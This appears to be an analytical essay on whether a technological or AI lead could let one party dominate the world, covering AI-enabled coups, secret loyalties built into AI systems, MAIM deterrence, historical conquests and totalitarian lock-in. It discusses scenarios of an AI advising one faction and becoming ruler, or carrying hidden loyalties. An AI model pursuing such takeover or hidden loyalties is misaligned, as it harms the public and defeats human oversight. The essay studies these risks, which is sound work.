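A rich enough leader might buy the world's land, mines and companies. Christiano argued that a firm with far better technology than everyone else could take over the world by selling its products, without hoarding anything. He also noted that a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90% if what it owned unexpectedly became what mattered most.

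Some owners would refuse to sell, and the rest would raise their prices once they saw what the buyer was doing. But the main obstacle is that ownership depends on governments. Kokotajlo expected a firm on this path to attract attention until a state taxed it, nationalised it or let others copy it. Christiano also thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take other people's.

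The British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's legal title to its property in Iran was of little use until foreign governments were willing to act on it. The company had one of the world's largest refineries at Abadan. In 1951 the Iranian parliament nationalised it, and the company could not take it back. Two years later, Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, and a new agreement gave the company a 40% share in a group that ran Iran's oil industry.

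Purchases become more dangerous when the buyer doesn't need the sellers. People who sell their farms and power stations get money, which is useful only if somebody will sell them food and electricity. If the leader then owns nearly all the farms and power stations, it could threaten to withhold both necessities.

### Seizing a state from within

The last route, a coup aided by AI, requires the smallest lead over the outside world. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described it in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup by senior officials collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

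Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government might replace officials and troops with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. A developer, or an insider with enough access, might build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later installs. A small group might also have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or hacking, while everyone who might stop them has weaker AI. The three can combine, since a president and the head of an AI company could each supply what the other lacks.

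In his reply to Christiano's doubts about companies, Kokotajlo similarly imagined a corporation gaining control of the American government rather than going to war with it. The corporation would use lobbying and activism strengthened by technology, and perhaps some less honest methods. Small groups often gain control of large organisations. He usually pictured the company's own AI as already in charge of the company.

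This route would let a company use the state, the strongest restraint on companies, against everyone else. The state protects a corner shop from Amazon only as long as Amazon doesn't run the state. A group that took over the country with the best AI would also gain its army, its treasury and perhaps nuclear weapons, without first having to surpass any of them.

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies meant to preserve the need for other people's consent. Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors can search the systems for hidden loyalties. Armies can buy AI from several developers and require more than one official to approve important orders. Legislatures and courts can have access to AI as good as the president's. These measures are much easier to set up before AI replaces the people who might refuse to take part, and a government that already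 wants to abuse its power has little reason to adopt them. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a large AI model has no secret loyalty, so an audit can only reduce the risk.

### Alliances, secrecy and openness

Sandberg thought the distribution of power mattered more than the size of the leader. Suppose five parties have strengths of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4. The strongest can beat any one of the others, but those four have a combined strength of 23, so together they could outmatch it even if quarrels and delays wasted half their strength. If the leader jumps to 50 before the others notice, no alliance will be strong enough.

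In 1916, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that a force's strength in open battle depends on the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the *square* of their number. By this rule, a leader outnumbered five to one by an alliance needs weapons 25 times as effective to match it. But the rule assumes that each side can hurt the other. Kokotajlo thought that one ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the old type, in which case it would matter little how many countries contributed old ships.

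An alliance against the leader also has to form, and each member would rather leave the effort to the others. The leader can also offer the second strongest party a share of the gains. Kokotajlo noted that the second to tenth most powerful states could always defeat the first together, but states don't usually do this. He expected AI projects to form two or three blocs of similar strength. An alliance that pooled its research would also have trouble keeping it secret from the leader.

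This is why Sandberg feared secret jumps. He expected everyone to watch closely for anyone trying to pull ahead, but software and mathematics are easier to hide than shipyards. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978, and didn't learn of the earlier work for years.

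Sandberg proposed that the leading players demand openness from one another. Each gains from a rule that binds them all, because none wants to be surprised. Openness would also let weaker parties reassure the leader that they were not preparing an attack. Developers could let inspectors test what a model can do while keeping its weights and training methods private. But inspectors can test only the models they know about, and full openness about methods would help every developer catch up, including reckless ones.

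Offers of openness may also fail to persuade. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences the United States hoped to develop. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans were then unwilling to share even milking machines.

Internal divisions may weaken a leading group. Sandberg reasoned that the most advanced group would be growing fastest, so the differences among its members would also widen fastest. The strains could split the group or slow it down, particularly if its work needed many kinds of specialist. Exterminating the weak would make the strains worse, because those just below the top would wonder whether they were next. Bostrom observed that a single AI would not have rival factions, so one of people's protections against human conspiracies would not work against it.

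### Deterrence by sabotage

Those who can't match a leader may still be able to hurt it. Sandberg thought that as technology advances, terror weapons become easier to make and defences don't improve fast enough to keep up. A leader could try to grow until nothing could harm it, but it would have to know in advance when it would reach that point, and the others would keep learning from it in the meantime. Goodwill would reduce the danger but not remove it.

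Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred both sides in the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would know this and so would not try. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the sabotage would have to happen before the dangerous system exists, because afterwards might be too late.

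The proposal rests on the belief that the first nation to build superintelligence could use it to create still better AI, improve its cyber defences and speed up military research, until even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Wildeford summarises this belief in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* before criticising the proposal. A rival that holds this belief has reason to take large risks.

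A government's incentive to sabotage a rival's project depends on what it can see of that project. If war and subjection would be equally bad, the government gains from sabotage only when it cuts the chance of subjection by more than it raises the chance of war. Suppose the government thinks a foreign project has a 30% chance of leading to its subjection, and sabotage would reduce that to 10%. It would gain from sabotage that raised the risk of war by less than 20 percentage points. If inspections showed that the chance of subjection was only 5%, sabotage could reduce it by at most five points, and might no longer be worth the risk of war.

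AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this kind of observation is harder to do reliably than the plan's inventors acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether the researchers inside have discovered a better way to train AI. A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake.

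*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some merit in the plan, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up. But it doubts that sabotage could do more than delay progress, and warns of military escalation. It also points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles, and every crisis would become more dangerous. The security that a responsible developer ought to have against thieves and spies would therefore weaken the milder forms of deterrence.

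*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics in AI Frontiers, argues that the race to superintelligence creates the tension whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A state that feared for its survival would consider sabotage anyway, and agreed rules might help it decide more calmly. This is a reasonable defence of discussing limits in advance, but it doesn't make a rival's research easier to see. A threat between states would also do little to stop a small group from taking over its own state, unless foreigners noticed in time and cared enough to intervene.

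### Power that nobody uses

Hanson's 2008 post on competing firms originally described an innovation as "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he didn't mean that by the word. He wrote that a single mind could be more powerful than any other and still be quite friendly, as long as it "doesn't run around killing people or telling them what to do".

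The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to worry about such a mind anyway. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions, even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master may go years without a cruel order, but he still has to keep the master in a good mood, and he can't object if that mood changes.

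On Pettit's account, people living beside Yudkowsky's friendly mind would be dominated if they had no way to check it. They would also be in subjection as defined earlier. Yudkowsky could still be right that the mind was friendly, because its values and behaviour don't determine whether other people can check it. Conversely, a government that taxes its citizens interferes with them constantly, but Pettit doesn't count this as domination if they have effective control over what it does.

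Bostrom went further than Yudkowsky in imagining a leader persuasive enough to talk most of the world's people into uniting under a fair and representative government. Bostrom wasn't sure there would be any convincing moral objection if the leader meant to benefit everybody. Pettit's account suggests that good intentions would not be enough if people could not have resisted the persuasion, though this objection would weaken if they could later vote the new government out.

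Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that Pettit gives too much weight to the mere capacity to interfere. They argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so you lose almost no freedom if a powerful neighbour will almost certainly leave you alone. This is persuasive for a single decision by a ruler you know well, but a lasting advantage passes to successors. If each new ruler had a 5% chance of being a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant among twenty would be about 64%.

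An AI might not have successors. If engineers could prove that its values would never change, that would remove most of Carter and Kramer's worry. Pettit's worry would remain, because people would be relying on values they could no longer question or correct. An error in the proof would be serious, because nobody could do anything about it.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson has raised a different difficulty. If the mere capacity to coerce is domination, everyone is always dominated, because any large enough group could combine to coerce the rest. Pettit holds that only an agent, either a person or an organised body, can dominate. This excludes a crowd that could only conceivably unite, but not a standing alliance with its own command and weapons, so the difficulty still affects Sandberg's hope for alliances. An alliance strong enough to restrain the leader could also coerce a weak country that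 had never threatened anyone, and that country would need some way to hold the alliance to account.

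## What earlier large leads did to those behind

Several groups in the past have had much larger technological leads than any AI developer has now, and some of them conquered the people behind them. In a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that the record of such leads is a better guide to the next one than a detailed story about how it might unfold. In the terms he borrowed from the decision researchers Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, an *inside view* forecasts from the details of the case at hand, and an *outside view* forecasts from statistics on similar cases. For example, the time the neighbours' kitchens took usually predicts how long a new kitchen will take better than the builder's schedule does.

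### Hanson's outside view

Hanson counted perhaps four occasions on which something began to grow much faster than anything had before.

| Transition | When faster growth began | What grew | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | About 550 million years ago | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Humans | About 2 million years ago | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | About 4700 BC | Population | 860 years |
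| Industry | About 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published the same month, Hanson noted that farming had sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double in a week to a month. The method is imprecise, and a 1998 version that Hanson summarises in *The Economics of Science Fiction* gave a doubling time of one month to four years.

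Early adopters gained from each transition, but Hanson thought that their gains over everyone else had become smaller each time. He suggested three reasons.

One is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. At 25 years per generation, the economy doubled about every 9,200 generations among hunters, every 34 among farmers, and more than once per generation in the industrial era. Suppose the first group to adopt an innovation keeps its advantage for a tenth of a doubling time and raises 1% more surviving children per generation than its neighbours. A group of hunters would keep the advantage for 920 generations, enough to multiply its numbers more than 9,000-fold relative to its neighbours. A group of farmers would keep it for three or four generations and gain about 3%.

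Another is that information leaks more easily, a point Hanson stressed again in his later post on competing firms. A useful mutation in an early animal could spread only as that animal's descendants displaced others, but a hunter could learn to farm by watching a farmer.

Hanson's remaining reason is that groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. He thought that Western Europe as a whole had pulled ahead in the Industrial Revolution. Britain started it but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while the region gained much more on outsiders. As trade connects larger parts of the world, a small group should find it harder to leave everyone else behind. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

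### How far the pattern can be trusted

Four numbers chosen at random will fall in descending order one time in 24, and nobody has measured the four gains that Hanson was comparing. Yudkowsky made a broader complaint in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted that outside views work for predicting when students will finish homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished. But researchers can observe hundreds of students doing similar work, whereas the growth transitions are few and very different.

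The choice of comparison can also decide the answer, a problem Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". Hanson compared self-improving AI to farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have compared it to the origin of life, and another writer had compared it to failed prophecies of a new world. Hanson replied that his projection from farming and industry was only part of his case. He thought people should judge each comparison by how well its concepts had worked before, and asked Yudkowsky how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had done.

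A trend can also end when its causes change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why computer chips should keep improving at their historical pace once machines much smarter than people were designing them. The same question applies to Hanson's trend. Hanson noted that his argument about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. If the economy doubled every month and an AI could copy itself in an hour, about 720 generations would fit into each doubling, which is closer to the hunters' situation than to ours.

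One reader of Hanson's post thought that AI would also be much easier to keep secret than farming or machinery, because its owner can keep the code on a server. To keep its machines secret, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but in 1789 Samuel Slater sailed to America having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning mill. An employee leaving an AI developer could likewise memorize a training method, but not a large model's weights.

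The same reader argued that farming had put nobody out of work and that workers displaced by industry had found other jobs, while AI might take most of the economy out of human hands. Hanson largely agreed with that forecast. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and that capable enough machines could push them below what most people need to live on. Owners of land and businesses would grow rich about as fast as the economy grew, and a small part of that wealth could keep everyone comfortable, but people who owned nothing would depend on others to share it. Hanson predicted moderate inequality between early adopters and their competitors, which gives little reassurance to people who have only their labour to sell.

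His argument also depends on whether copying speeds up along with growth, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about. If the economy doubled every month and rivals took a tenth of a month to copy the leader, the leader would be 7% ahead. If they took half a year, the leader would be six doublings ahead, or 64 times their size. Copying has sped up in the past. Farming took about 5,000 years to spread from the Middle East to Britain, while Slater's mill opened in Rhode Island about twenty years after the first successful water-powered cotton mill in England. This is good evidence for Hanson's view of the last transition, but in both cases people did the copying, at a human pace.

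### Britain, its neighbours and everyone else

The textbook *A History of Western Society* reproduces the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 115 |
| Belgium | 9 | 10 | 28 | 56 | 88 |
| France | 9 | 9 | 20 | 39 | 59 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 15 | 52 | 85 |
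| United States | 4 | 9 | 21 | 69 | 126 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Hanson's account of Britain and its neighbours fits 1913 better than 1860. Britain's output per person rose from 1.25 times Germany's in 1750 to more than four times in 1860, then fell back to about 1.35 times by 1913. Germany reached Britain's 1860 level around 1905, about 45 years later. Despite this long lead, Britain never ruled Germany, France or Belgium, and the United States had overtaken it by 1913.

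The gap with Asia kept widening. Britain's industrial output per person was 1.4 times India's in 1750, 21 times in 1860 and nearly 60 times in 1913, though rounding in the Indian figure could put the last ratio anywhere from 46 to 77. The gap grew partly because industry declined in India and China, where cheap factory cloth ruined many hand spinners and weavers. India could not protect them with tariffs, because Britain set its trade policy. Gaps in income were much smaller. By Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person in Western Europe was about 2.7 times Africa's in 1820 and a little over five times in 1913.

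Europeans also took control of much more land. Milestone Documents' *Origins and Modes* puts their share of the world's land at about 35% in 1800 and around 85% just before the First World War. These figures overstate how much of the world Europe ruled. The economist Rick Szostak's figure of 84% for 1914 includes former European colonies in the Americas, such as the United States and Brazil, which had been independent for generations.

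An industrial lead did not automatically let a country rule those behind it. According to *How did Western imperialism change after 1880?*, Western trade between 1816 and 1880 left countries such as China and Japan "opened" but politically independent, and the rush for territory came later. In 1880, Britain's industrial output per person was about 22 times China's, but China had roughly ten times as many people, so Britain's total output was only about twice as large. Britain could defeat China's navy and force China to give up Hong Kong and open its ports, but governing the whole country would have been a far larger task. By contrast, the East India Company had won Bengal in 1757, when Britain had hardly any industrial lead over India.

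### Weapons, politics and local help

Historians disagree about how much technology contributed to European conquest. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick emphasised steamboats, quick-firing guns and quinine, which protected Europeans from the malaria that had kept them out of most of Africa's interior. These made conquest cheap enough to attempt. At Omdurman in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of their own.

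Other scholars put more weight on politics. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), traced Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons to centuries of war among rival rulers, none of whom could conquer all the others. Ronald Robinson stressed that European rule depended on local people who cooperated with it. In 1900, British India had about 300 million people and an army with two Indian soldiers for every British one. J. C. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over the great Asian powers before the industrial era, and often needed their permission to trade.

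Politics and imported technology helped Ethiopia and Japan escape conquest. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles and cannon from Europeans, persuaded rival nobles to fight together, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan, which American warships had forced to open its ports in the 1850s, built a modern army and navy and defeated Russia in 1905. Both had time to buy or copy what they lacked, and governments that could organise the effort.

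### The Spanish conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests to argue that a small force can win without an overwhelming advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. In little more than two years, he brought down the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor at a meeting. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men, but he took major ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannon.

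Kokotajlo attributed the invaders' success to technology combined with the skill in strategy and diplomacy they had gained from earlier conquests. He concluded that an AI with few resources might likewise take over without miraculous weapons. It might begin as an adviser to one group of people, help them defeat the others, and end up as the real ruler.

Readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs during the war, and an epidemic had killed an Inca emperor and set off a civil war between his sons before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long histories. He pointed out that Afonso had succeeded without an epidemic. But Afonso's conquests, which owed the least to disease, were also the most limited. He seized ports instead of whole empires,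 and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea to rival merchants.

The small number of Spaniards is also misleading. For the final attack on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that the peoples of Mexico were divided. Many were looking for allies against each other, and the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, used Cortés for their own war. Spanish writers had reason to play this down. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how their accounts presented a brutal conquest as a just war.

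In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo gave diplomacy a larger role. He described conquest as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. He also gave less weight to Spanish equipment, noting that many of the invaders exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

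Other expeditions failed. About 300 men marched inland through Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, drove out most of the Spanish settlers around 1600 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. Even the Incas began to adapt within a few years. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in the 1530s and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital.

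These conquests make it harder to dismiss the threat from a small group just because the rest of the world is richer. But they depended on large numbers of people who preferred the newcomers to their existing rulers, and a developer or an AI would need similar support. The allies had little protection once the common enemy had fallen. Spain broke its treaties with them and took control of the whole region, although the Tlaxcalans kept some privileges.

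### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In the four years between, only the United States had atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs was much weaker in practice than it sounded. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. All were stored unassembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, and those would have needed bases in places such as Britain to reach most Soviet targets. The B-29 bombers that President Truman sent to Britain during the Berlin blockade could not carry atomic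 bombs.

By 1949 the stockpile had grown to around 200, but American officers still doubted that it could win a war. That May, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times that many people in the Second World War and kept fighting. Although it could not strike American cities, it could invade America's allies in Western Europe, and the committee did not expect the bombing to prevent this or to force a surrender.

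The American government was also unwilling to go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly. It had cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and few voters wanted another war. In 1946 it proposed placing atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that an all-out American effort to build bombs, followed by threats and if necessary attacks on any rival programme, might have secured the monopoly permanently. This might have worked, but the Americans would have had to accept a war that could have killed millions of people, and to start before they knew how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date was the middle of 1953, but the first Soviet test came the following month.

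Spies helped shorten the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. The Americans stayed far ahead, with about 300 bombs in 1950 against perhaps five Soviet ones, but they now had to reckon with nuclear retaliation.

Japan had no such protection in August 1945. It had already lost most of its navy and merchant ships and was facing a Soviet attack when it surrendered, within days of the second atomic bomb. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. Two bombs may have been enough to help end the war because Japan was already beaten and could not hit back. The Soviet Union had won its war and could hit back, so even 200 bombs were too few to subdue it.

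### What decided the outcome

In each of these cases, which side ended up subject to the other depended on how much force each could use where they met, counting its allies and its ability to retaliate. General wealth or technology is a poor guide to the outcome.

| Lead | Ratio that mattered | How long the lead lasted | Who became subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| British industry over its neighbours | Military strength, which stayed fairly even | Several decades | None of the neighbours |
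| European industry over Asia and Africa | Weapons, transport and organisation on the spot | More than a century | Most of Africa and much of Asia, but not Japan or Ethiopia |
| Spain in Mexico and Peru | Strength of the Spanish side including local allies | Long enough to seize capitals, though resistance lasted decades | The Aztecs, the Incas and eventually Spain's own allies |
| The American atomic monopoly | Bombs that could reach their targets, against the Soviet army in Europe | Four years | Not the Soviet Union |

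None of these leaders subdued all its strongest rivals. Britain coexisted with France and Germany, Spain with Portugal and the Ottoman Empire, and the United States with the Soviet Union. The people who lost their independence were mostly outsiders who could not threaten the leader's home territory and whose own rulers were often at war with each other. This partly supports Hanson, since connected competitors did stay fairly equal, but that equality did not stop them from subjugating hundreds of millions of weaker people.

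Those who escaped domination usually had time to respond. Japan had about four decades between the arrival of American warships in 1853 and its victory over China in 1895. On Maddison's figures, the world economy roughly doubled in that period. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thought it might, a country in Japan's position would have about a month to respond before the economy doubled.

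## Whether civilisation or only smaller entities are at risk

A country with only a month to respond to a new technology might lose its independence. That would be a disaster for its people, but humanity as a whole might lose nothing permanently.

### Four levels of harm

A technological lead can harm a company, a state, a population or humanity as a whole, and harm at one level often stops there. Compaq bought the struggling computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in 1998, and the world's supply of computers kept growing. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, but its 16 million people became citizens of a richer and freer country. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Cambodia still survived as a state, and life in most of the world went on as before.

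In 2002, Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. By this test, one state could conquer all the others without causing an existential catastrophe, if its empire collapsed after fifty years and the survivors rebuilt. But the conquest of one small country could be an existential catastrophe if that country was the last place from which anyone could challenge a worldwide tyranny. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a dystopia with no way out as an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people survive in it.

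In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives reasons to treat extinction as less of a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. These guesses suggest that extinction might mainly change who lives in this part of the universe. People who fear that AI will replace us believe that some civilisations are better than others. MacAskill sees no reason to apply that belief only to AI, since a world led by the United States might also differ in lasting ways from one led by China.

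### Why the losses might stay small

Inequality doesn't destroy anything by itself. When a firm fails, its customers buy from the winner, its engineers find other jobs, and its patents remain public. Portugal, the Netherlands and Britain all lost their leading positions, yet their people are much richer now than when they led. A conqueror also has reason to preserve the farms, laboratories and skilled workers that made the conquest worthwhile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power isn't enough to establish that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

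However, knowledge and institutions survive only if the winner leaves them alone. In 1562 the Spanish friar Diego de Landa burned the Maya books he found in Yucatán, and only four Maya books are known to survive anywhere. The reassuring historical record also comes from winners who needed the losers' labour, a restraint that Drexler feared would disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a state run on AI might come to see people as threats or inconveniences to manage.

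### Permanent bad rule

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last. The worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted twelve years, and Soviet and Chinese rule became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether this was inherent in such regimes or just luck.

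Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian state lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may weaken their faith. A regime without rivals could shut out such influences with little harm to itself. Caplan therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

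80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. A totalitarian regime would have to arise, dominate much or all of the world, and entrench itself. Past regimes fell to foreign enemies, resistance at home or failed successions, and a lasting one would have to overcome all three. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in 1,400.

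*Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how a ruler might try to do that, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The ruler would write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and give that AI authority over the police and army. Storing copies in many places would protect the AI from sabotage. As the working versions learned and changed, the regime could load the original to check them for drift. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A future ruler might also design citizens who wanted to obey, so the regime would need no secret police.

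A short period of secure rule might be enough to start this process. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a government that was secure for ten years might use that time to develop technology that kept it secure for a hundred years, and then use those hundred years to extend its security to a thousand.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rule by threats and loyalty, but an AI agent cannot be frightened into confessing and feels no devotion to the leader. AI would also put many citizens out of work and give them a grievance. This is a good reason to doubt that dictators will control their AI, but an AI that escapes its dictator might not free anyone else, and unemployed citizens have less power to strike. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has kept an AI's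 goals fixed for even a few decades while it learned about a changing world. Any procedure for checking those goals would also need to tell a harmless new interpretation from a real change.

Bad rule might follow even if a democracy developed the technology first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American victory in a race to superintelligence would probably not preserve liberal democracy. Courts and elections evolved to restrain much weaker rulers, and they might not be able to check whoever controlled the superintelligence.

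### A mistake with nobody left to correct it

In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed modern genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Biologists in other countries continued to work on genetics. When Lysenko lost his influence in the 1960s, Soviet scientists could learn what they had missed from foreign books and laboratories. If a world government had made the same mistake, there would have been no foreign laboratories to learn from.

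*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes several ways in which other states limit the damage when one goes wrong. They may overtake it or invade it. Its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach those who stay, and reformers can point to more successful neighbours. None of this would be possible if a single agency ruled everyone. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of adopting some ruinous policy in the next century. If there are ten independent governments, the chance that all of them adopt it is one in ten billion. With a single world government, it is 10%. Having several governments still lowers the risk in practice, though by less than this, because real governments copy each other's mistakes.

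A singleton could protect itself by keeping some variety, and Bostrom suggests that a good one might maintain different societies in different regions. A centralised government may also handle emergencies well. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book containing Caplan's chapter, highlights his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously.

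Most mistakes are also reversible. A world government that suppressed genetics might lose fifty years of medical progress and then reverse the policy. The mistakes that threaten civilisation are those that destroy the ability to try again, such as handing control to an AI that will not give it back.

### War before the gap opens

Those falling behind may fight while they still have a chance. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why a bargain might not prevent this. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units to each. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning it all and would lose 10 units in the fighting. War is therefore worth 40 units to each on average, less than the 50 each would get by dividing the territory, so both should prefer to divide it. But if one country will be unbeatable in five years, it could then take the other's half, and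 it can't convincingly promise not to.

In 1914, some German leaders wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming in about 1917, though historians disagree about how much this contributed to the war. In 1963, American officials discussed with the Soviet Union how to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, and considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. They did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments commonly fear growing rivals, but they often decide that waiting is less dangerous than war.

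Uncertainty about who will win gives countries that are behind a reason to wait rather than start a preventive war. In "Total Tech Wars", a chapter in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson points out that a disruptive technology gives hope to those who are behind and worries those who are ahead. A country that is losing under the present technology might prefer to gamble on the next one. The danger of preventive war is greatest when the follower thinks the leader is certain to win.

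That belief could be mistaken. Hanson warned that an AI project which announced a plan for its AI to take over the world might provoke serious conflict even if the plan could never work. He compared such a project to a person who says he will squash an ant but badly underestimates how the ant can respond.

A war between major powers could harm far more people than the domination it was meant to prevent. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine as soot blocked sunlight. Other researchers expect less soot and less cooling. Even by Xia and colleagues' estimate, billions would survive, so whether such a war would be existential depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

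### Terror weapons and repression

The terror weapons that worried Sandberg could remain a danger long after one party had won. The leaders don't know who might use one, so they start to watch and control everyone weaker than themselves. They lose the help those people might have given them, and the people have a reason to attack if they discover what the leaders are doing. The leaders then have more to fear and tighten their control again. Sandberg called this paranoia "a memetic cancer", an idea that keeps growing once it has taken hold.

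Goodwill alone might not prevent this. Suppose a billion people could make a catastrophic weapon, and each has a one in ten billion chance of using it in a given year. The chance of an attack is then about 10% a year, and an attack within fifty years is almost certain. If kindness and shared wealth halved the yearly risk, the chance over fifty years would still be about 92%.

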